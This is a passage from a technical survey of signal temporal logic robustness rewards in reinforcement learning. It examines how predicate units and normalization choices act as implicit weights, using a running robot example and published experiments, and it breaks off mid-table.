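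*Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) states that the weighted Chebyshev method can find every weakly Pareto-optimal solution without assuming convexity. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the method can also identify all weakly Pareto-optimal policies in reinforcement learning. However, *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) points out that weighted sums fail to generate the non-convex parts of the set of best trade-offs.

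The running example shows how large this difference can be. A weighted sum of its two margins is

k(0.5u − 0.3) + (1.8 − 2u),

which changes by 0.5k − 2 per unit of u. If k is below 4, the best choice is u = 0, and the robot never moves. If k is above 4, the best choice is u = 1, and the robot breaks the speed limit. At exactly 4, all values of u score the same. No coefficients single out a run that satisfies the task, whereas the minimum gives a satisfying run for every positive k. The contrast is this stark because the trade-off between the margins is a straight line. With a suitably curved trade-off, a weighted sum could also have its best value inside the satisfying range.

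A predicate's scale has less influence than a coefficient in a weighted sum. If a satisfying run is available and the outcome of each choice is certain, no choice of scales can make a violating run score higher than a satisfying one, because a surplus on one requirement cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Among satisfying runs, though, the scales can select any weakly Pareto-optimal one.

The "weakly" matters in practice because the minimum doesn't change when a margin other than the smallest improves, so a run with avoidable waste can tie for best. For this reason, Wierzbicki says the plain max-min approach should be used "with extreme care, if at all". Emmerich and Deutz give a standard fix, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the costs to the objective. If the costs have different units, that sum depends on the units too.

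In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, for example, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) trained a neural network to predict how a system moves, then used an optimizer to search for action sequences with high predicted robustness. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, the formula required the cart to always stay within 0.1 of the center and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. They note that robustness can never exceed 0.1, because even a cart exactly at the center has a position margin of only 0.1.

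The cap also lets the pole lean considerably without lowering the score. With the angle in degrees and the cart at the center, robustness stays at its maximum until the pole leans more than 11.9 degrees, when the margin to the 12-degree limit falls below 0.1. In radians, the limit is about 0.209, so the score starts to fall at 6.3 degrees. The controller still consistently kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in evaluation, probably because a cart can't stay at the center for long under a leaning pole. If a formula's two quantities were unrelated, meeting the requirement on one would not help to meet the requirement on the other.

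### A task that cannot be met

The guarantee that the best run satisfies the task does not apply when no run can satisfy it. Suppose the speed limit in the running example drops to 1.0 m/s. The speed requirement is now u < 0.5, while the distance requirement is still u > 0.6. No u meets both, so satisfaction probability is zero for every u and cannot rank the options. Robustness does rank them, but the ranking depends on the units used for speed and distance.

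| Distance in | Best u | Closest distance | Beyond the 20 cm limit by | Top speed | Over the speed limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meters | 0.52 | 24.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 1.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| centimeters | 0.596 | 20.2 cm | 0.2 cm | 1.19 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

With distance in meters, the robot nearly keeps to the speed limit but stops well short of the target. With distance in centimeters, it nearly reaches the required distance but exceeds the speed limit by 19%. Every u strictly between 0.5 and 0.6 is best for some k. If the speed limit protects people nearby, the difference matters, even though no one chose it. The formula does not specify which requirement should give way unless the designer adds explicit priorities.

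### Averages over uncertain runs

Soundness applies to one trajectory at a time, but a policy in a noisy environment produces different trajectories. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, define the best policy as the one with the highest expected robustness. This expected value can be positive even if some runs fail, and in that case the scales can affect whether the policy satisfies the task at all.

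Policies A and B are invented examples that use the running example's original limits. Policy A produces the same margins in every run. Half of policy B's runs are better than A's, and the other half slightly exceed the speed limit.

| Policy | Share of runs | Distance margin | Speed margin | Robustness, distance in m | Robustness, distance in cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 0.05 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 | 0.5 |
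| B | half | 0.15 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| B | half | 0.15 m | −0.02 m/s | −0.02 | −0.02 |

With distance in meters, B has the higher average, 0.065 against 0.05, even though it fails half the time. With distance in centimeters, A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.24. A learner that maximizes the average would therefore switch from B to A merely because the unit changed. The satisfaction probability is 1 for A and 0.5 for B in either unit.

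Li, Ma and Belta's method introduces a further dependence on scale. The minimum has corners, which get in the way of optimizers that follow slopes, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. For two margins it is

−(1/β) · ln(exp(−βm₁) + exp(−βm₂)),

where a larger β gives a closer match. Multiplying both margins by 100 has the same effect on the best choice as multiplying β by 100, so the overall scale now matters as well as the ratios. In the running example with β = 9, a value they used in their experiments, the best u falls from 0.84 to 0.78. If the programmer switches to centimeters and centimeters per second and leaves β at 9, it rises back to almost 0.84.

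They also state that a large enough β leaves the best solution unchanged, and sketch a proof. The running example is an exception, because its smoothed optimum lies below 0.84 by ln(4)/(2.5β), which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. In their experiments, a simulated vehicle had to reach goals around an obstacle. All the predicates concerned positions or distances, so the tests did not involve mixed units.

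### What a mixed robustness value means

With distance in meters, the best u gives the running example a robustness of 0.12, which stands for both 12 cm of spare distance and 0.12 m/s of spare speed. With distance in centimeters, the best u gives 0.58, which stands for 0.58 cm and 0.58 m/s. Neither number is a length or a speed, and the second is larger even though the robot does not get nearly as close to the target.

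Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) recognize the same problem in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, which extends robustness to a logic that can also refer to particular times and values, for monitors that check a system while it runs. They note that each predicate's robustness carries the units of the quantity it compares. If a formula combines predicates with different physical units, the maximum for "or" compares incompatible quantities, and the result "lacks a direct physical interpretation". The same follows for "and", which they define through "or" and "not". They trace the limitation to the standard robustness of signal temporal logic and suggest normalization as a practical mitigation.

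Their example of a formula about a single signal shows what is lost when a formula mixes units. No more than 10 time units after a trigger, the signal must settle within 0.5 of some constant value and stay there for 8 time units. In the best available window, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best constant is the midpoint, 2.375, and the signal strays 0.625 from it, so robustness is −0.125. Moving the peaks and troughs 0.125 toward the middle would be just enough to make the signal satisfy the formula. The robustness of −0.04 in the infeasible version of the running example can't be read this way, since the robot is 0.04 m too far away and 0.04 m/s too fast.

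A monitor may need only the sign of the robustness, which remains correct whatever the scales. A learner that maximizes robustness also responds to its size, so when a formula joins two predicates with "or", their scales can decide which one the learner pursues. Suppose a robot low on battery must either come within 0.5 m of a charger or cut its power draw below 20 watts, and it has time for only one. It could get to 0.2 m from the charger, with a margin of 0.3 m, or down to 15 watts, with a margin of 5 watts. Cutting power scores higher if distance is in meters (5 against 0.3), but approaching the charger scores higher if distance is in millimeters (300 against 5).

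Robustness values from different tasks are hard to compare for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues report an average of about 7.7 for a car that must stay 15 to 50 units behind another car, and about 0.017 for a parking task with a tolerance of 0.02 in each coordinate. The first score is roughly 450 times the second, but the parking controller came closer to its maximum, because the highest possible score is 17.5 for the car-following task and 0.02 for parking.

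### The arm and toaster experiments

Li and colleagues' experiments are early evidence in favor of robustness rewards. They also bear on scaling, though the headline results do not show how. In the first task, a simulated arm had to reach a goal and stay there without hitting either of two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, coming within the same 0.2 of each, without returning to any of them or hitting any of three obstacles. Noise disturbed the commands to the joints in both tasks.

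They compared three rewards:

- the robustness of the formula;
- a discrete reward with fixed payments, such as 5 for visiting the goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 inside an obstacle;
- a continuous weighted sum of distances, with the coefficients chosen by grid search.

Li and colleagues trained each with REPS on four random seeds. Because the discrete and continuous rewards are available at every step, they also tried these rewards with a version of REPS that uses this information, but it helped only slightly.

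On the first task, a well-tuned weighted sum did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better, and the discrete reward failed to produce a useful policy because the arm rarely received it. The second task depends on order, which the formula expresses directly. The weighted sum had to combine attraction to the next goal with repulsion from the other two, even though a later goal might lie in a useful direction.

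Li and colleagues scored every policy by its robustness to put the results on one scale, citing the measure's soundness. But this measure favors policies trained to maximize it, since a policy that satisfies the task with small margins scores lower than one with large margins. The share of runs that satisfied the formula would have been more neutral.

Every predicate in these two tasks compared a distance in the plane with a number, so the units were not mixed. But the formula for the Baxter robot's toast task mixed lengths, angles and the gripper opening. The robot had to reach the slot with the gripper closed, open it there and keep it open, without hitting the table or the toaster. During training, Li and colleagues removed the toaster and let the arm pass through the space the toaster would have occupied, with a penalty that grew with depth.

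For comparison, they wrote a reward with three terms: the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the error in the gripper opening. The desired opening switched from closed to open once the arm came within 3 cm of the center of the slot. They tuned this reward by hand and reported the best result. In ten trials of each learned policy, the one trained on robustness placed the toast every time, while the one trained on the comparison reward failed to learn when to open the gripper.

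Li and colleagues attribute the result largely to the coefficients, whose values they could not search thoroughly on a physical robot. Training took 80 rounds of 10 trajectories at about 6 seconds each, or about 80 minutes of motion. Only the ratios between the coefficients matter, but even trying five values for each of the two ratios would take 25 trainings and about 33 hours of motion, not counting time to reset the robot.

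Yet their own reward needed scales, so they rescaled the gripper margins by hand. The toast formula also has three kinds of quantity, which leaves two ratios between scales to set. Li and colleagues write that a robustness reward may be "susceptible to scaling", because the agent could put all its effort into one subtask whose margin changes on a different scale. They conclude that proper normalization is required and leave automatic methods to future work.

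One part of their formula, "gripper closed until in the slot", shows why the rescaling could matter. Suppose the arm starts half a meter outside the slot region and later enters it, with the gripper 20 units too far open the whole time. The rule for "until" scores each moment and keeps the largest score. The first moment scores −0.5, the slot margin, because there are no earlier gripper readings to count. The moment of entry scores −20 because of the gripper, so the reward for this part is −0.5. If the robot learns to hold the gripper only 1 unit too far open, the score at entry rises to −1, but the reward stays at −0.5. When the gripper margins are divided by 100, the same improvement raises the reward from −0.2 to −0.01.

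The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of logic from the effect of scaling. The more successful reward combined a logical structure with hand-scaled gripper margins, while the other used a weighted sum with hand-tuned coefficients. It would help to train one policy on robustness with the raw gripper margins and another on a weighted sum of the same rescaled margins. If the first failed and the second succeeded, scaling would be the better explanation. If the first succeeded and the second failed, the better explanation would be the use of the minimum and maximum.

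Other differences make the result harder to interpret. The comparison reward had no terms for orientation or for the table, though the formula covered both. It also rewarded the arm at every moment for staying away from the toaster, even though the slot it had to reach is part of the toaster. A designer could remove that conflict and still use a weighted sum by penalizing the arm only for entering the forbidden region. The ten trials for each reward tested one learned policy, so they do not show how often a new training run would succeed.

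### Effort on the binding requirement

Li and colleagues defend robustness with an argument that does not depend on these experiments. They say the minimum and maximum make the learner work on whichever requirement currently limits the score. The arm needs to learn about the toaster only when it is about to hit it, and at other times it can work on reaching the slot or timing the gripper. A weighted sum achieves something similar only with the right coefficients. On this account, the scales may influence the final choice among good runs, but the learner still works on the requirement that limits the score.

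This is correct for a conjunction with exactly one violated requirement. That requirement has the only negative margin, so its margin is the smallest under any positive scales. In the running example, only the distance requirement fails when u is below 0.6, and only the speed requirement fails when u is above 0.9. In both cases, increasing robustness moves the robot toward the satisfying range whether the programmer uses meters or centimeters, though the scales still affect how much the reward changes.

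Units affect which requirement counts as the bottleneck when two or more fail, and also when all of them hold and the learner is choosing among satisfying runs. A robot often fails several requirements at once early in training, so the reply is weakest when the learner most needs guidance. If all the margins measure the same kind of quantity, as in the planar-arm tasks, comparing them at least has a physical meaning, but a centimeter of clearance from a person may still matter more than a centimeter of error at the goal.

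The bottleneck can also be something that the controller cannot influence. Suppose the running example's formula, with the original speed limit of 1.8 m/s, also requires the room to stay below 20 °C, and the room is at 25 °C, so the temperature margin is −5. With distance in meters, neither of the other margins falls below −0.3, so robustness is −5 for every u and moving doesn't raise it. With distance in millimeters, the distance margin is below −5 until u reaches 0.59, so the robot learns to approach to 20.5 cm, but going the last half centimeter doesn't raise robustness. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the temperature would add the same amount to every run and leave their order unchanged.

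## The view that a common scale solves the problem

Converting every margin to a common scale before taking the minimum seems to be a simple remedy for mixed units. On this view, the scales of predicates act as weights in a robustness reward only when the designer skips this routine step. A single conversion rule for all predicates would leave nothing to tune by hand.

### Dividing by the range

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot whose position runs from 0 to 10 and whose battery level runs from 0 to 100. The task requires a position above 5 and a battery level above 30. At position 6 with the battery at 80, the raw margins are 1 and 50, so the robustness of the conjunction is 1. At that position, it would be 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100. They conclude that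 the raw score is not a meaningful measure of how well the robot satisfies the formula, and that normalization is "essential in practice".

Their method maps each signal to the interval from −1 to 1 and takes half the difference between the signal and its threshold. Position 6 becomes 0.2 and its threshold becomes 0, which gives a margin of 0.1. Battery level 80 becomes 0.6 and its threshold becomes −0.4, which gives a margin of 0.5. These are the raw margins, 1 and 50, divided by the signals' ranges, 10 and 100. A change of units multiplies the raw margin and the range by the same factor, so the normalized margin stays the same.

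However, normalization alone does little about the complaint in the example, because most of the insensitivity comes from taking the minimum rather than from the scales. The minimum of the two margins is now 0.1 and stays there for every battery level from 40 upward. Before normalization, the score stopped changing once the battery level passed 31.

The result also depends on the range, which may have little to do with the task. Suppose the same robot has to pass the same line at 5, but in a corridor 100 units long. At position 6 its normalized margin is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and changes in the battery level above 31 again have no effect on the score.

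The running example shows how much the choice of range can matter. The robot's distance to the target runs from 0 to 0.5 m and its speed from 0 to 2 m/s. Dividing the margins by these ranges gives

(0.5u − 0.3)/0.5 = u − 0.6  and  (1.8 − 2u)/2 = 0.9 − u,

which are equal at u = 0.75. A designer could just as reasonably divide each margin by its threshold, so that it measures the percentage by which the robot beats the requirement. This gives

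(0.5u − 0.3)/0.2 = 2.5u − 1.5  and  (1.8 − 2u)/1.8 ≈ 1 − 1.11u,

which are equal at u ≈ 0.69. A third designer might take the range of distances from the room, which is 5 m long.

| Distance margin divided by | Speed margin divided by | Best u | Closest distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (range in this task) | 2 m/s (range) | 0.75 | 12.5 cm | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.2 m (threshold) | 1.8 m/s (threshold) | 0.69 | 15.4 cm | 1.38 m/s |
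| 5 m (length of the room) | 2 m/s (range) | 0.87 | 6.4 cm | 1.75 m/s |

None of these results changes if the programmer switches to centimeters, so normalization removes the accidental effect of units. But the three rules produce different behavior, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. The first gives the robot a surplus of 15% of the range on both requirements, and the second makes it beat both by 23%. Dividing by the threshold also makes the result depend on where the scale starts. A limit of 20 °C is 293 kelvins, and dividing by 293 instead of 20 makes the temperature margin about 15 times smaller. The rule is also undefined when the threshold is zero.

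A defender can fairly reply that a designer who picks one rule in advance and applies it everywhere has not tuned anything by hand. But the resulting trade-off may still not be the one the designer wants, and a designer who dislikes it can change it by adopting a different range. Because the ranges set the ratio between the scales, the designer can still select any satisfying u by choosing them.

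### Means in place of the minimum

Mehdipour and colleagues also replace the minimum and maximum, so that improving any requirement can raise the score. For n requirements joined by "and", with normalized margins m₁ to mₙ, their arithmetic-geometric mean robustness works as follows:

- If every margin is positive, the score is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + mᵢ, minus 1.
- If any margin is zero or negative, the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by n, and positive margins count as zero.

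"Always" applies the same rule across time. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image, which averages the positive margins if at least one is positive, and the score is still sound.

In the battery example, the score is √(1.1 × 1.5) − 1 ≈ 0.28 with the battery at 80 and 0.10 with the battery at 40, so a fuller battery now raises the score. The averages also add preferences that the formula does not express. "Eventually above the threshold" scores 0.125 if the signal exceeds the threshold by 0.5 at one of four moments, and 0.5 if it does so at all four. Ordinary robustness is 0.5 in both cases. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret the new "eventually" as meaning that the condition should be satisfied as early and for as long as possible, which suits a robot that should stay in a region but not one that only needs to pass through.

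They tested the effect on a simulated robot that had to visit two square regions. They computed one sequence of control inputs with the new score and another with the smooth approximation of the minimum, and added random noise to both. Across 100 simulations at various noise levels, the robot failed the task 41% of the time with the new score and 58% of the time with the smooth minimum. The new score plausibly did better because the robot stayed longer in each region. Both regions were defined by positions in the same plane, so the experiment doesn't show whether normalization makes different quantities comparable.

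Scales can matter more under this mean than under the minimum. When the margins are small, √((1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)) − 1 is close to (m₁ + m₂)/2, so among satisfying runs the score behaves much like a weighted sum with the scales as coefficients. The table applies this mean to the running example. Only the first row follows the definition of Mehdipour and colleagues, who require division by the range.

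| Scaling of the margins | Where the score is highest among satisfying runs |
|---|---|
| divided by the range | u = 0.75, but the score varies only from about 0.14 to 0.15 |
| divided by the threshold | as close as possible to u = 0.9, the speed limit |
| raw, in meters and meters per second | as close as possible to u = 0.6, the distance limit |

In the second row, the score rises to about 0.32 just below u = 0.9 and drops to 0 at u = 0.9, where the speed margin is zero. A learner that follows this score will therefore drive the robot close to a violation.

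The added 1 in the formula causes this dependence. The plain product m₁ · m₂ ranks satisfying runs in the same order at any scale, because multiplying one margin by 100 multiplies every run's product by 100. In the running example, the product is largest at u = 0.75 in any units. But the product of two negative margins is positive, so it cannot rank runs that fail. Raising one margin to a power would also reintroduce weights, with the exponent acting as the weight.

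### Comparisons of robustness definitions

Scaling also doesn't stop the minimum from ignoring every margin but the smallest, so a learner may get no credit for partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They propose a weighted average in which the smallest margin counts most, and compare it with the minimum and with the arithmetic-geometric mean.

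In their test task, a simulated robot in a plane must repeatedly visit two circular regions, with no more than 4 seconds between visits to either one. They trained 25 times for each combination of robustness definition and guidance, a feedback controller that steers exploration toward good timing. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Robustness definition | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
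|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New weighted average | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new definition led to satisfying behavior 20–25% sooner than the minimum did, though without guidance it found a feasible solution less often. Varnai and Dimarogonas attribute the poor results of the arithmetic-geometric mean mostly to its sudden jumps, which their learning method handles badly. They also suspect that it rewards large surpluses too much. Their printed formula for the mean averages the positive margins of a violated conjunction, whereas Mehdipour and colleagues average the negative ones. This is probably a misprint, since Varnai and Dimarogonas describe the measure as sound, but code that followed the printed formula would have rewarded some failures, which could also explain the poor results.

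Varnai and Dimarogonas did not need to normalize their predicates by hand, because both are distances in the same plane and both regions have a radius of 0.2. They list "scale-invariance" as a desirable property, meaning that multiplying all the margins by the same factor should multiply the score by that factor. The minimum and their new average have this property, but the arithmetic-geometric mean does not, because its formula includes an added 1. The property does not cover cases where only one margin changes scale.

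Ranges are harder to set in locomotion tasks. In *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, Singh and Saha (2025) use formulas for simulated robots that combine a safety requirement, such as not falling, with a requirement to keep making progress. They observe that the progress margin grows as the robot moves, while the safety margin stays within a fixed range, so the minimum usually depends on safety alone. Dividing by the range requires an upper limit on progress, but the distance covered has no natural limit. The designer might multiply the episode length by a plausible top speed, but that speed is a guess about behavior the robot has yet to learn.

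Singh and Saha propose a smooth score and report that it clearly outperforms the earlier definitions. The score is not sound, but they argue that a reward does not need to be. They judge the trained controllers partly by distance covered, control effort and whether the run stayed safe. These measures don't favor any one of the rewards, unlike the robustness scores in Li and colleagues' comparison.

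### Bounded functions

When a quantity has no natural range, a bounded function can still compress its margin. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) uses tanh for prediction rather than control, to estimate how well a system satisfies a new formula from its results on other formulas, without running the system again. The signals typically stay between −3 and 3, so the predicates "x is at least 10" and "x is at least 10 million" are both false almost all the time, but at x = 0 their margins are −10 and −10 million. A few training formulas with enormous scores can dominate the fit. With tanh, both margins become −1 to eight decimal places.

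Compressing robustness with tanh reduced the median relative error for signals with three components from 4.5% to 0.6%. These errors aren't directly comparable, because one model predicts raw robustness and the other predicts the compressed value. A fairer test is how often each model predicts the correct sign. Both did so more than 96% of the time, and the model with tanh was always more accurate.

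Compression helps a predictor but is less useful to a controller that has to make the first predicate true. Raising the signal from 0 to 3 moves it nearly a third of the way to 10 but increases the compressed margin by less than two millionths.

Compression also does not solve the problem of units. Because tanh is increasing, the smaller of tanh(m₁) and tanh(m₂) is the tanh of the smaller margin. The same holds for the maximum, so the robustness of the whole formula is the tanh of its ordinary robustness, and every run keeps its rank. The best u in the running example therefore depends on the unit of distance as before. Averages over uncertain runs can change, but in the earlier example, changing the unit still reverses which of policies A and B scores higher.

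To make margins comparable, the designer has to divide each one by some number before applying tanh, and that number acts as a range. When Bortolussi and colleagues apply their method to signals from other systems, they standardize each signal by subtracting its sample mean and dividing by its sample standard deviation. Taking the scale from data in this way works well for a fixed collection of trajectories, but in reinforcement learning the data depend on the policy. A robot that barely moves early in training has a small spread of speeds, so even a small speed margin would count heavily. Once the robot learns to move, the spread grows and the same margin counts for less. Recomputing the scale during training would therefore change the reward as the behavior changes.

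### Probability as the common unit

Probabilities have no physical units, so they look like a natural common scale for different properties. A 0.9 probability that the robot is close enough seems directly comparable to a 0.9 probability that it is slow enough.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, apply this idea to traffic rules. Some of their predicates have no obvious margin. "In the same lane as another vehicle", for instance, means that the number of lanes that both vehicles occupy is above zero. Instead of writing a margin by hand for each predicate, they work out how likely it is to keep its present truth value:

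1. They check whether the predicate is true now.
2. They sample 1,000 ways in which the car could move over the next 1.5 seconds, and use recorded movements for the other vehicles.
3. At each step of 0.04 seconds, they find the share of samples in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. They average this share over the steps.
4. They rescale the average so that the lowest value for that predicate becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now. They take the lowest and highest values from recorded highway traffic.

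Because the sampling is slow, they train a regression model on the results, which takes less than 5 milliseconds per predicate on average.

The average from step 3 is already a probability, but the rescaling in step 4 gives each predicate its own scale again. In the recorded traffic, the average ranges from about 0.19 to 0.99 when "in the same lane" is true, but only from about 0.387 to 0.415 when "brakes abruptly" is true. After rescaling, a difference of one percentage point in the average counts about 28 times as much for braking as for sharing a lane. This ratio is computed from the traffic data rather than chosen, but it reflects how much the averages varied, not how important the rules are.

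The probability also depends on choices made by hand. It is the share of sampled maneuvers that preserve the predicate. Lin and colleagues sample final speeds up to 17.25 m/s above or below the present speed, and final positions up to 5 m to either side. A wider sideways range would include more lane changes and lower the estimated probability that "in the same lane" remains true. The estimate equals a real driver's probability of preserving the predicate only if the samples match how people drive. Lin and colleagues note that other sampling distributions are possible when the pattern of behavior is known.

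### Reward machines with uncertain labels

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) treat each margin m as a noisy reading and take the predicate to be true with probability h(m), where h rises from 0 to 1 and describes the assumed noise. A reward machine then tracks these probabilities instead of definite labels.

Signal temporal logic has time limits, so the machine needs clocks. Bozkurt and colleagues start from an automaton that can split into several copies at an "and", all of which have to succeed. At an "or", the learner chooses a branch as an extra action. Each time step goes as follows:

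1. The machine computes h(m) for every predicate.
2. It finds the probability of each possible set of labels by multiplying h(m) for the predicates in the set and 1 − h(m) for the others.
3. It spreads its probability over the automaton's states accordingly. An "and" divides the probability equally between its branches, and a branch that starts a new time limit gets its own entry in a memory list, with its own clock.
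4. It pays a reward proportional to the total probability in accepting states.

The policy receives the memory list with the environment's state, just as it receives the automaton's state when an ordinary reward machine is used. A robustness reward for a general formula would instead require the policy to remember much of the trajectory.

Their worked example has a target region from 3 to 5 on a line. The system must eventually reach the region and, after any departure, return within 1 time unit. The probability that the system counts as inside at margin m is h(m) = 0.5 + m, limited to between 0 and 1. At position 3.1 the margin is 0.1, so this probability is 0.6. The machine treats the remaining 0.4 as a departure and splits it equally, so 0.2 stays in the accepting state that monitors future departures and 0.2 starts a countdown. The accepting probability is therefore 0.8, and the reward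 is 0.08. Ordinary labels would count position 3.1 as inside and give the full reward of 0.1.

Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below that maximum, the equal split at every "and" weights the branches equally. If the system can satisfy only one of two branches, the reward does not reflect which one matters more.

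#### The experiments

They tested the method in five simulated environments: a cart with a pole (CartPole), three robot arms (Reacher, Pusher and Fetch) and a robotic hand (Adroit). In each, the formula refers to a single number x, the horizontal position of the cart, fingertip, gripper or hand. The partial task is to move above 3, then below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full task adds that after every visit to either target region, x must return to between −2 and 2 within 30 time steps. (As printed, the predicate functions for this central region have the wrong signs, and no state could satisfy both. The text gives the intended region.)

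Bozkurt and colleagues compared four approaches, all trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

- the reward machine with uncertain labels;
- the same machine with hard labels, each simply true or false;
- a policy that sees the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x and receives the formula's robustness as its reward at each step;
- a recurrent neural network, which can learn what to remember, with the same robustness reward.

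Bozkurt and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps per run, with five random seeds. On the partial task, both reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the other approaches everywhere except in Fetch, where the others were competitive. On the full task, the policies trained on robustness got much worse, while both reward machines satisfied the formula always or nearly always. They report these results as learning curves, which they smoothed by first taking the maximum over nearby evaluations, so the curves look somewhat better than the underlying results.

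The comparison with the robustness rewards does not isolate the effect of scale. The reward machines had both a different reward and a memory designed for the formula, and either could explain their success.

The comparison between the two reward machines is more informative because only the labels differ. Their satisfaction rates were generally similar, so information about margins was not needed to learn the task, which supports the view that labels are enough. However, the uncertain labels, which carry that information, usually led to higher robustness, meaning that the policies satisfied the task with more room to spare.

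The extra room may simply come from stricter effective thresholds. In the experiments, progress toward success has probability 0 at a threshold and reaches probability 1 only one unit beyond it, while a failure begins to count one unit before its threshold. A visit to the first target region therefore earns full credit only if x is between 4 and 5, although any value between 3 and 6 satisfies the formula. A visit between 4 and 5 has a robustness of at least 1, and the maximum is 1.5, at x = 4.5. Hard labels with the thresholds moved to 4 and 5 might have produced the same extra room. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether the probabilities made a difference.

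#### The width of the noise

All the predicates in these experiments use one signal, so the experiments don't test whether probability makes different quantities comparable. Scale still matters because the five environments have different ranges of motion. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore shift x to start around zero and multiply it by a factor specific to each environment, which brings the thresholds within reach. The noise function always has a width of 1 in the rescaled signal. If one unit stood for 5 cm in one of the arms, the first target would begin 15 cm from the center and the supposed noise would span 5 cm. Doubling the length of a unit would double both distances without changing the formula.

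When predicates measure two kinds of quantity, a fixed width makes the result depend on the units again. With h(m) = 0.5 + m, cut off at 0 and 1, the speed margin of 0.5 m/s in the running example at u = 0.65 means that the speed requirement holds with probability 1. The distance margin is 2.5 cm, so the distance requirement holds with probability 0.525 if distance is in meters (m = 0.025) and 1 if it is in centimeters (m = 2.5). The probability that the run satisfies both requirements is therefore also 0.525 or 1, depending on the unit. The designer could choose a separate width for each predicate, but the ratio between the widths would then have the same effect as the ratio between scales.

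### A scale fixed by measurement

The noise in this method is hypothetical, but a designer could measure the real noise. Suppose tests show that the robot's distance sensor has a standard error of 5 cm and its speed sensor a standard error of 0.1 m/s. Dividing the margins by these numbers gives

(0.5u − 0.3)/0.05 = 10u − 6  and  (1.8 − 2u)/0.1 = 18 − 20u,

which are equal at u = 0.8. The robot comes within 10 cm of the target at a top speed of 1.6 m/s, and each margin is two standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single reading at that distance or speed will give the wrong truth value about 2.3% of the time.

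This scale has a meaning outside the reward. Two designers with the same sensors will get the same number even if they disagree about how the robot should behave, and a third person can repeat the measurement. The result also depends little on using the minimum. If the errors are independent, maximizing the probability that both readings are correct gives u ≈ 0.79.

The scale also responds sensibly to changes in the equipment. With a better distance sensor, accurate to 1 cm, the best u falls to 0.69. The robot then needs less spare distance to ensure the same confidence that it is close enough, so it can stay further below the speed limit. In contrast, moving to a longer room changes the range of distances but not the reliability of any reading.

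A normalizing range set only by the designer's preferences is a weight expressed in physical units. Measured noise can set the range instead if the margin is meant to protect against wrong readings. Noise doesn't help a designer who wants a slower robot because people nearby find fast ones alarming. Scaling by noise also treats wrong readings of distance and speed as equally serious. If a wrong distance reading leads to a misplaced part and a wrong speed reading leads to an injury, the designer still has to state which requirement comes first.

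## The view that priorities should be written into the specification

A Boolean formula does not rank its requirements, so in a robustness reward the units determine which requirement is sacrificed when they conflict and which gets more of the available margin. On this view, the designer should set these priorities explicitly and record them next to the formula, where other people can read them. The proposals differ in whether the designer writes the priorities as numbers, functions or a ranking.

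### Weights on the operators

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attach positive weights to the operators of a formula. Each part of an "and" or an "or" gets a weight, as does each moment covered by an "always" or an "eventually". Predicates have no weights. The weights do not affect the Boolean semantics, so the same trajectories satisfy the formula with or without them.

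The weights change only the robustness. In the version based on minimum and maximum, the designer's weights for the parts of an "and" are first divided by their total. If wᵢ is the resulting weight of part i and ρᵢ its robustness, the score of the whole is the smallest of these numbers:

- (1 − wᵢ)ρᵢ for each part that holds;
- wᵢρᵢ for each part that fails.

In their example, a signal must stay at or above 1 during one period (weight 4) and at or below 3 during another (weight 2). Dividing each weight by the total gives 2/3 and 1/3.

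| Signal | Robustness of each part | "At least 1", adjusted | "At most 3", adjusted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies both | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| violates both | −0.25 | −0.167 | −0.083 | −0.167 |

The more important requirement determines the score in both rows. An optimizer therefore improves that requirement until its surplus is twice the other's, or its shortfall is half the other's. The score is still sound because each wᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the weights don't change any signs.

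A plain scale factor can't express importance in this way. Suppose the designer of the running example cares more about speed than distance and multiplies the speed margin by 4. The robot then exceeds the limit by less when the task is infeasible, but it drives closer to the limit when the task is feasible, because the larger margin makes the speed requirement look safer than it is. The weighted logic avoids this by weighting failures by wᵢ and successes by 1 − wᵢ.

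| Treatment of speed | Top speed, limit 1.8 m/s (feasible) | Top speed, limit 1.0 m/s (infeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| no adjustment | 1.68 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
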